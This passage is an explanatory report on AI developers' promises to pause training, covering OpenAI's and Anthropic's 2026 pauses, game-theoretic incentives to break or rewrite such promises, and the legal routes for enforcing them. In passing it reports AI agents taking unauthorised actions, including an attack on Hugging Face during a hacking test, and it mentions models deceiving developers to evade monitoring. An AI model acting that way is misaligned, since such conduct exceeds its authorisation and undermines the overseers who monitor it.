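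OpenAI said it slowed down because of the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. It also wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework, so the framework explains only part of what it did. The monitoring it added before continuing takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it trained smaller models and looked for evidence that they behaved well. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after adding new safety and security requirements, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. OpenAI described the requirements in general terms, such as isolation from the internet, and did not name any outside body that had checked them before the restart.

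On 28 September, a month after restarting the large run, OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. KTVU's report includes no test result or threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short or what a later version would have to achieve.

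### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training.

Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models after three incidents that it disclosed in July, and briefly stopped its own tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the disclosure, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). As at OpenAI, the pauses were responses to incidents, and both companies asked METR to review what had happened.

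Anthropic announced two further pauses on 30 November, in an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. The company had stopped the general release of new frontier models and moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training is the first major stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of data.

The six-week pause applies to pre-training, while the halt to releases has no fixed length. News reports sometimes confused the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the six weeks as a delay to the public release of Anthropic's latest model. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguished between them and added that smaller-scale research would continue. Neither pause removed customers' access to existing Claude models.

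The halt to releases is closer to an ordinary if-then commitment. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Releases can resume when the classifiers improve. Anthropic had also limited its own use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring. So there was a measurement and a condition for restarting, but Amodei's statement gives no score for the classifiers or figure for the standard.

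Outsiders also can't easily tell which models the halt covers. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. That release is consistent with the halt if the halt began later or applied only to more capable models. Readers would not have to guess if the commitment had named the models it covered.

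No test result triggered the delay to pre-training. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said the delay was not caused by a safety or security incident, or by a credible concern that one had occurred. He wanted to hold Anthropic to a higher standard, with better alignment and more protection against theft of its model weights. Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional technical staff to this work. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems it had found in its internal systems.

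Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours that the real reason for the delay was that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed this, and some experts thought the rumours overblown. They are weak evidence against Amodei's statement. The summer's incidents may still have influenced what Anthropic considered an adequate standard, even if no new incident caused the delay.

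A company that pauses without a trigger doesn't wait for something to go wrong, but it also has no rule that anyone can hold it to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called Anthropic's measures "voluntary and unilateral", and he could have chosen two weeks, or none, without breaking a promise. The condition for ending the delay is also loose, since Anthropic may extend it beyond January if it is "not satisfied" with its progress. Earlier in the year, The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* quoted a passage, apparently from Anthropic, arguing that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The delay to pre-training meets none of these requirements very well.

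The delay may also achieve little, because so much other work continues. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model built by his organisation, the AI Futures Project, and estimated that a six-week delay to pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days.

Lifland compared this with another Anthropic measure. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research intended to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. In the forecasting model, keeping to this restriction throughout a period in which AI was rapidly improving AI would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The shorter restriction has the larger effect because it applies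 after each new model and slows the research that leads to the next one.

These estimates depend on many uncertain assumptions about how AI research will speed up, and Lifland thinks the figure for pre-training is slightly too low. He also wants a much longer pause than Amodei does. But the comparison is useful even without precise figures. The length of a pause, which made the headlines, matters less than whether researchers can make progress in other ways while it lasts. The forecast also doesn't count what Anthropic would gain if it used the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal.

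It is difficult to confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pre-training starts. The same post reports that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its 26 October filing for a public share sale. This is some reason to believe the delay is real, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. It also means that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before the essay presented it to the public.

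Anthropic now has outsiders who could check. Evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company with what it calls "employee-like access". thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators at the AI companies have received less access than that phrase implies, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator could confirm a start date just by seeing when the computing cluster began the job, but would need to see nearly everything to judge whether security and alignment had improved enough to justify starting.

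## Whether a company keeps the promise when pausing is costly

A company can sincerely promise to pause and still not want to when a poor score arrives. Game theorists call this the *commitment problem*. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his captive, but fears the captive will identify him to the police. The captive promises to keep quiet and means it, but both men know he will have no reason to keep quiet once he is free, so the promise doesn't get him released. Schelling advised the captive to confess to something disgraceful, or to do something disgraceful on the spot, so that the kidnapper could expose him if he talked. Schelling also pointed out that companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because it lets them make promises other people will rely on.

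Two other economists, Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that even a well-meaning government has this problem. Suppose it wants nobody to live on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build flood defences there. If people build houses anyway, the kindest thing it can do is protect them. People expect this, so they build. The government makes the best available choice at every step, but the country ends up worse off than if the government could not have changed its mind.

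A binding commitment helps this government only because other people predict what it will do and act on that prediction. If nobody wanted to live on the flood plain, the government would lose nothing by staying free to decide later. So part of the dispute over AI companies' promises is about whether anyone, such as employees, rivals or lawmakers, behaved differently because they expected a company to pause.

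### Three ways to avoid a pause

Suppose a large developer has promised not to release any model that scores above a threshold until its safeguards are ready. Its new model scores above the threshold, the safeguards are months away, and waiting for them would cost, say, $300 million.

The developer can pause, or it can avoid the pause in three ways. It can release the model anyway, openly breaking its promise. It can *shade* the test, either by faking a result or, more often, by interpreting an unwelcome one generously, for instance by deciding that the threshold was never meant for this kind of model. Or it can rewrite the rule so that it no longer requires a pause.

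| Response to the poor score | Chance that outsiders notice | Cost if they notice | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | does not matter | does not apply | $300m |
| Break the promise openly | 90% | $500m | $450m |
| Shade the test | 20% | $800m | $160m |
| Rewrite the rule | certain | $150m | $150m |

The expected cost of each option is the chance that it is discovered multiplied by the cost if it is. An open breach is a bad choice because customers and journalists will almost always notice it. Shading the test costs more if discovered, since it looks like fraud, but it goes undiscovered four times out of five. Rewriting the rule happens in public and costs $150 million in lost trust. A developer that cares only about money will therefore rewrite the rule rather than pause, or shade the test if it thinks its chance of getting caught is slightly lower than 20%.

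Now suppose an outside tester runs the evaluation, which raises the chance of detecting any shading to 50%. Shading then costs $400 million on average, more than the $300 million cost of pausing. But the developer doesn't pause, because it can still rewrite the rule for $150 million. The promise binds only if every way of avoiding the pause costs more than the pause itself, so rewriting would also have to cost more than $300 million.

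A promise that the developer can openly rewrite still secures some pauses, but only those that cost less than rewriting it. If a pause cost only $100 million, the developer would pause, because even rewriting the promise would cost more. The promise can also weaken while its wording stays the same. If the developer's sales grow until a pause would cost $500 million, even openly breaking the promise becomes cheaper than pausing.

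The developer can also rewrite the rule before it gets a poor score, which looks much less bad a year before a failed test than the week after one. Suppose the late change would cost $350 million and the early one $100 million, with the outside tester in place. After a poor score, the developer would pause, because that is its cheapest option at $300 million. But if it thinks the chance of a poor score next year is more than one in three, keeping the promise has an expected cost of more than $100 million, so it does better to rewrite the rule now. A month's public notice, as in Alder's plan, wouldn't prevent this, because the notice period would have to be longer than the developer can see ahead.

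The example so far assumes that the developer cares only about money. Suppose instead that its managers would pay $200 million to avoid the harm an early release might do. Without a promise, they would release the model, because a pause costs $300 million. With a promise, they would also have to rewrite it before releasing, which would cost $150 million in lost trust. That brings the total to $350 million, so they would pause. A promise can therefore lead managers to pause when their concern about harm isn't enough on its own. But if they come to believe that pausing would itself make the world more dangerous, they have a moral reason to get out of the promise, and the penalties have to be higher to stop them.

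### What Anthropic promised, and for how long

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's original explanation of its safety levels, in which the company wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is more direct, calling the policy a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

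Anthropic's policy always had an escape clause, in a footnote. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help to stop it. The clause in the second version of the policy was considerably broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

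Anthropic made other changes in October 2024, which it lists in the changelog of its current policy. The 2023 threshold for a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, set at a 50% success rate, became a "checkpoint". Reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation, but would no longer require stronger safeguards by itself. Anthropic said it now believed that abilities at that level did not call for stronger safeguards. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained, reasonably, that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. But a company can much more easily slant an argument it writes after seeing the results than a test score.

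In the same month, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. Some evaluations had left out basic techniques for getting the most from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Another set had not been designed to show the safety margin that the policy required. Anthropic considered the risk from these lapses minimal. Lapses of this kind make a dangerous model look safer, and outsiders know about these because Anthropic disclosed them.

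The promise had its first serious test in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer make a strong argument that its newest model gave little help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, so it activated a stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3, including classifiers to block dangerous requests and answers. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not need to pause. It had no proof that the model was dangerous, and a company trying to avoid its obligations could have waited for proof. This is the best evidence that the policy changed what Anthropic did, though Anthropic says the burden of complying was reasonable in this case.

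Anthropic also relaxed one of its ASL-3 security requirements in the month it had to meet it. Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the list of people against whom the security measures had to protect the model's weights. Until then, the only insiders Anthropic had explicitly excluded from that list were highly sophisticated ones working for a foreign state. Now it excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that the danger at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that a handful of employees who might steal the weights made little difference.

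By February 2026 Anthropic's models were close to another threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, keeping a promise it had made a few months earlier so that it would not rely on those judgements alone.

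Two weeks later Anthropic withdrew the pledge in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It no longer promised to pause on its own whenever it could not keep the risks from its models acceptable. It also replaced the two thresholds for automated research with one, set at about the level of the higher threshold. The stronger protections it had expected to need for future models, including security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did.

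Anthropic gave three reasons in the announcement. First, tests could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, because Anthropic's models now passed most of the quick biology tests, while slower studies gave ambiguous results and were out of date by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the highest levels of protection alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, that called its top level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

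Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* linked the decision to an ultimatum that week from the American defence secretary, who wanted unrestricted military use of Anthropic's technology. The article gives no evidence that the ultimatum caused the change, although the timing is suggestive. People inside Anthropic had been working toward the change for much longer.

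Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, without restoring the pledge. Version 3.1, in April 2026, explicitly stated that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. In version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even when the policy doesn't require it.

### Karnofsky's case for withdrawing it

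Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, led the work on version 3.0 and had argued for the change for about a year. He has worked full-time at Anthropic since January 2025 and is married to its president, so he is not a neutral source. But he saw from the inside how the old policy worked, and some of what he reports is unflattering to the company.

Karnofsky thinks the policy did good where its goal was difficult but achievable. Anthropic's models became much harder to *jailbreak*, or trick into giving forbidden help with chemical and biological weapons, and he doubts that this would have happened without something like the policy. Staff had to build classifiers, run them cheaply on every product, deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get other companies that sold access to Claude to use the same protections.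 Many of the people involved had other priorities, and a published goal backed by leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Karnofsky is less sure that jailbreak resistance deserved so much effort, and he worries that a similar drive to protect model weights drew attention away from ordinary security.

He thinks the policy worked mainly because people wanted to avoid embarrassing the company and annoying its leaders by missing a public goal, not because they expected training to stop. If so, Anthropic could drop the pause and keep most of the benefit. But missing the goal may have been so embarrassing because Anthropic had promised to pause if it did. The public goal and the promise to pause were in place together for more than two years, so Anthropic's experience can't separate their effects.

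His second argument is that a promise to pause puts pressure on a company to shade its judgments about its models and safeguards. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protections by then without pausing, perhaps for years, so declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have done the company great damage. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the dangerous abilities, or that the safeguards were on schedule. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions. But he was one of the people closest to the policy, and he confirms that the incentive in the model above is real.

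If a company doesn't have to pause when it finds that a model is dangerous, it has less reason to play down the danger, and Karnofsky expects the new Risk Reports to be more honest for this reason. The drawback is that a finding of danger no longer triggers a pause. In his second post on version 3.0, thezvi relays another critic's point that if a company can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would make it pause, self-governance isn't working. On that view, Anthropic should have kept the promise to pause and had someone else do the measuring.

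An outside judge would have helped less than it might seem. If the available tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, an independent tester will be as uncertain as the company, though less tempted to resolve the doubt in the company's favour. And a company facing a pause of several years can still rewrite its promise once it becomes too risky to slant its reading of the results.

Karnofsky's third argument is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. He rejects the common view that AI companies are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, where each gains by continuing whatever the others do, although all would be better off if they all stopped. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also doesn't expect a lone pause to alarm governments into acting. For a long time, developers will be unable to show either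 that the risks are low or that they are high. A company that pauses during that period will seem to be crying wolf, and may be ignored later when the evidence is better.

Like a government that promised not to protect houses built on a flood plain, a company that promised to pause may find that keeping its promise looks harmful when the time comes. Whether pausing really would be harmful depends on factors such as how far ahead the company is and whether the pause would improve its safeguards. A company with a year's lead could pause for six months and still be ahead. Karnofsky accepts that stopping alone might someday be the best way to sound the alarm, but he doesn't want the company to commit to it in advance.

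He also predicted that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Six months later, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra under its framework, before it was sure the model had reached the threshold. This is at most a small counterexample, because the pause was partial and short, and an attack by OpenAI's own agents had just given it another reason to stop. A pause may also cost less than companies fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its November 2026 pause.

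### What the critics say Anthropic broke

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks Anthropic for announcing in advance that it would not keep its promises. He still thinks it broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes it harder for companies and governments to trust one another's commitments in future.

Karnofsky's defence is partly that the promise was never as strong as people thought, because Anthropic could always revise the policy and the escape clause had been there from the start. He has also said that a voluntary pause was not a central aim of such policies, which he expected to work mostly by preparing the way for regulation. His 2024 Carnegie paper supports both sides, since it described commitments to delay a model if necessary but also recommended escape clauses for when a less careful rival was about to overtake the developer.

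He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund agree that the company gave this impression and add that it failed to correct it. Some critics recalled Anthropic employees repeatedly telling them that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. But Ulysses's crew had orders to ignore him if he asked to be untied, whereas Anthropic's board could release the company from the policy whenever it liked, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

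Critics say that people chose jobs because of the impression Anthropic's pledge gave. Karnofsky replied that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what to whom, and since most of the relevant conversations were private, outsiders can't easily settle the point. But people could have relied on the public pledge without any private assurance. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He doesn't name the pledge as one of those practices, but it would be odd if Anthropic's best-known safety promise had played no part. If it did help with recruiting, Anthropic benefited from a promise that it later decided not to keep.

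Critics also say that Anthropic drew the wrong conclusion from its own argument. If one company can't act safely alone because its rivals won't stop, they argue, the remedy is a rule that applies to all of them. Williams and Freund think Anthropic did less to get stronger regulation than its reasoning required, though they allow for the difficult politics. Karnofsky had treated the lack of political will mostly as a fact to plan around. Critics answered that what a leading developer says in public can strengthen or weaken that will.

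The new policy partly meets this objection. If Anthropic goes ahead with a model in an industry it considers highly dangerous, partly by arguing that rivals pose the danger anyway, its Risk Report must describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The board and the Trust must approve the report if that argument plays a major role. By November 2026 Amodei was proposing legislation that included limits on the speed of AI development, but he still called stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable".

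Williams and Freund ended up between the two camps. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but came to agree with most of it. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge, actually pause, and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its model added little risk even if that was untrue. Or it could drop the pledge and explain why. They preferred the third option because they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep a commitment the company wouldn't follow.

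They also wrote that dropping the pledge made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the three-exits model, this is consistent with the view that Anthropic wouldn't have paused anyway, because a company that would break its pledge when pausing is expensive can still keep it when pausing costs little. Anthropic might never have stopped for two years but might have held a model back for six weeks to avoid bad headlines, and Version 3.0 dropped the commitment to do either.

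Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will treat the change as permission to weaken their own promises without adopting the new reports. They suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability.

### A list of goals with dates

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the pledge. The roadmap lists safety goals, many with target dates. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and covers its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

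Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records how one of the company's goals turned out. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find ways to jailbreak its models. In February 2026 it set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all of those outsiders together, for the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons. The target date was 1 January 2027, and a report would compare the two sets of findings. Anthropic said it had "moderate confidence" of success because the task was a research problem.

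The company recorded the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system and compared that system with the bounties it ran on its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September.

This commitment has much in common with Alder's plan. It has a method of comparison, a standard to reach and a deadline, and anyone can see whether Anthropic claimed success on time. But it has no outside judge, and the comparison leaves more room for opinion than a count of failures would, because someone must decide whether one set of jailbreaks is more serious than another. If the method had failed, the only consequence would have been embarrassment, and Anthropic could still have released its next model the same day.

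Karnofsky would say that embarrassment is enough to make a company keep its promise, and that people work harder toward a goal they think they can reach. This result fits his view, but it would also be expected if the goal had been easy or if Anthropic had meant to build the system anyway. When a company chooses a goal because it is achievable, outsiders learn little about what the company would do when safety and sales conflict.

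Another goal on the roadmap was to finish the first phase of Anthropic's "moonshot" research into security by 15 May 2026. On 5 May, Anthropic moved the date to 30 September. It explained in its list of changes that it wanted to use the same resources to speed up a different goal, on improving security across the board. This may well have been the right decision, and Karnofsky himself thought Anthropic had neglected ordinary security. But while the roadmap makes such changes visible, it also makes them very easy. Anthropic postponed this deadline by four and a half months with ten days' notice and a short note.

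Anthropic has said it will strive not to make a goal less ambitious just because it can't meet it. But it can change the roadmap's contents at any time, so thezvi calls the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The plan is still worth publishing, because outsiders can learn much more from it about Anthropic's next steps than they could from the old policy. However, it covers the work Anthropic hopes to finish, while the pledge concerned what Anthropic would refuse to do if its safety work fell behind.

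### Clauses that depend on competitors

Two of Anthropic's promises to delay remain in an appendix, and both depend on other companies. They apply only to what Anthropic calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. OpenAI had added a competitor clause to its own framework in April 2025, which, unlike Anthropic's current clauses, permits the company to do less.

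| Clause | What sets it off | What follows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | A reckless rival is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions | Only in an extreme emergency in which AI would help |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Make a serious case to the US government for regulation |
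| OpenAI, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Confirm the facts, announce the change, judge that it adds no meaningful risk overall, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, 2026, when ahead | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic must delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
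| Anthropic, 2026, when rivals are careful | Strong evidence that every rival with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | Anthropic must delay until its safeguards are as good | Anthropic assesses its rivals as best it can |

The older clauses started from strict safeguards and let the company relax them if a rival behaved badly. Anthropic's current clauses start from a lower level and require it to do more if its rivals behave well or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to similar results with perfect information, but developers keep their most advanced models secret, and Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't know enough to tell whether a clause applies. When evidence about rivals is lacking, Anthropic is now free to proceed, whereas the older clauses would have kept the strict safeguards in place.

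The first of the current clauses may be particularly hard to trigger. It binds Anthropic only if Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a comparable model. Several companies are racing to do so, and any of them may already have one that it hasn't released.

OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it applies only after a rival has released a dangerous model, not when a rival is merely on course to pass a threshold. It also requires OpenAI to announce the change. OpenAI must stay more protective than the rival, but this ties the minimum to the least careful company in the market. If a rival releases a dangerous model with almost no safeguards, OpenAI can meet the requirement with rather few of its own.

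OpenAI must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This condition becomes easier to meet as other developers' models become more dangerous. Suppose five developers each release a model that adds a 0.2% chance of catastrophe every year. Each can argue that its own model makes little difference given the other four, but together they add about 1% a year. Anthropic's original pledge did not allow this argument, because it limited the risk from the company's own models regardless of what other developers did.

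## Legal force and outside checks

Suppose Alder finds its nine failures in July and keeps selling the chatbot. The university can tell everyone that Alder broke its promise, but it can't make Alder stop. The law determines whether anyone else can, and there are five main routes.

| Route | Who can act | What they must prove | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks | Usually a state's attorney general | The company broke a rule in its framework | A fine |
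| Consumer-protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a state's attorney general, sometimes customers | A claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | An order to change, sometimes refunds or fines |
| Securities law | Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission | The company misled investors about something important, usually knowingly or recklessly | Damages or fines |
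| Contract | The other party to the contract | The company broke a term, usually causing a loss | Compensation, occasionally an order to perform |
| Product regulation | A regulator with authority over the product | Whatever the statute requires; for new drugs, the company must prove safety | An order to withhold or withdraw the product |

If the pharmacies' contracts include the March plan, they can sue Alder for breaking it. A patient who read the plan on Alder's website usually can't, because he has no agreement with Alder. A large customer could likewise write an AI developer's safety framework into a purchase contract and gain a right to sue over breaches that the public lacks.

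Securities law matters once a company sells shares to the public. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (September 2026) that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Such warnings protect the company because investors who knew about a danger can hardly complain that Anthropic hid it. For the same reason, secretly abandoning a promise to pause is much riskier legally than abandoning it publicly.

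Consumer-protection law has a similar gap. A company that meant its promise and later withdrew it openly has not obviously deceived anyone. The case is stronger against a company that claims to be following its framework when it isn't. These laws therefore make it riskier for a company to skew a test, but do much less to stop it from changing the framework.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish, and then "comply with", a framework describing how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. Only the attorney general can sue a company that doesn't comply, for up to $1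 million per violation.

SB 53 does not require a pause, but if a company writes that it will stop training above some threshold, it is legally bound to do so. If it writes only that a committee will consider the matter, it can comply by holding the meeting. The duty to comply therefore has force only where a rule is clear enough to break. xAI's limit on lying was such a rule until xAI dropped it.

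SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a developer could change its rule on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons four weeks later. The law sets no standard for those reasons. Alder, by contrast, has to give a month's notice before a change.

The penalty is small for companies of this size. Gallagher reported in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, amendments had cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. An earlier draft analysed by the California Assembly would have required annual outside audits of compliance from 2030, but the final law does not.

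SB 53's whistleblower protections may deter companies more than its fine does. Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can report violations to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. In the earlier example of a $300 million pause, better detection added $240 million to the expected cost of skewing a test. An engineer who knows she can safely call the attorney general could improve detection that much, while a $1 million fine would add almost nothing to the expected cost.

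Companies must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow and generally requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face caused none of these, as far as anyone has reported. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test, so lawyers could argue about whether the attack counted.

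### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and made the bill similar to California's law. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

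The European Union comes closest to requiring a pause. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets out one way to meet that duty. Signatories agree to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they determine its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures, which may include withholding or recalling the model.

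The company still makes that judgment, but the European Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the company to restrict or withdraw it. A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, has to satisfy the Commission another way. The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them.

| | California | New York | European Union |
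|---|---|---|---|
| Must a company pause? | Only if its own framework requires it | Only if its own framework requires it | Code signatories must not proceed with unacceptable risks; the Commission can order a withdrawal |
| May it weaken its framework? | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days | Yes, on similar terms | Yes, if it gives the EU's AI Office the new version and reasons, but the duties in the Act remain |
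| Maximum fine | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |

For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine of 3% is $600 million. The expected fine would exceed the $300 million cost of the pause in the earlier example if the company thought it more likely than not that the Commission would catch it and impose the maximum. California's fine would be less than the cost of the pause even if detection were certain, unless a court counted hundreds of separate violations.

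### Did OpenAI break its own rule?

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this classification required safeguards against *misalignment*, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. As Gallagher recounts, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

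OpenAI called the rule ambiguous and said it had intended the rule only for models that could also work alone for long periods. This makes some sense as policy, because a model that can write an attack but loses track of its task after an hour is unlikely to carry out a plan of its own. OpenAI also raised the problem in its own report, where critics could find it, and said publicly that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

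The critics replied that the framework tied the safeguards to the cybersecurity level alone. OpenAI's defence also relied on long-range autonomy, a condition it could not test well. With Astra in August, OpenAI treated the same kind of doubt as a reason for caution. If it had reasoned that way in February, it would have applied the misalignment safeguards until it had a good test of autonomy.

The critics seem to have the better argument, because OpenAI wrote the rule and could have included the second condition. Winning in court would be harder, because the attorney general would have to convince a judge that the framework had one clear meaning or that OpenAI's reading was unreasonable. American courts often interpret an ambiguous contract term against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 has no such rule. The attorney general could also argue that "activating associated safeguards" was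 misleading, though the admission on page 29 would help OpenAI show good faith.

No court has ruled on the dispute. Even if OpenAI lost, it could pay the fine and amend the clause for the next model.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while the bill was before the legislature. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its requirements. Its fuller Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers that don't trigger any mandatory safeguards. In his post on Amodei's second essay, thezvi complains that Anthropic made one submission for the law and another "for real".

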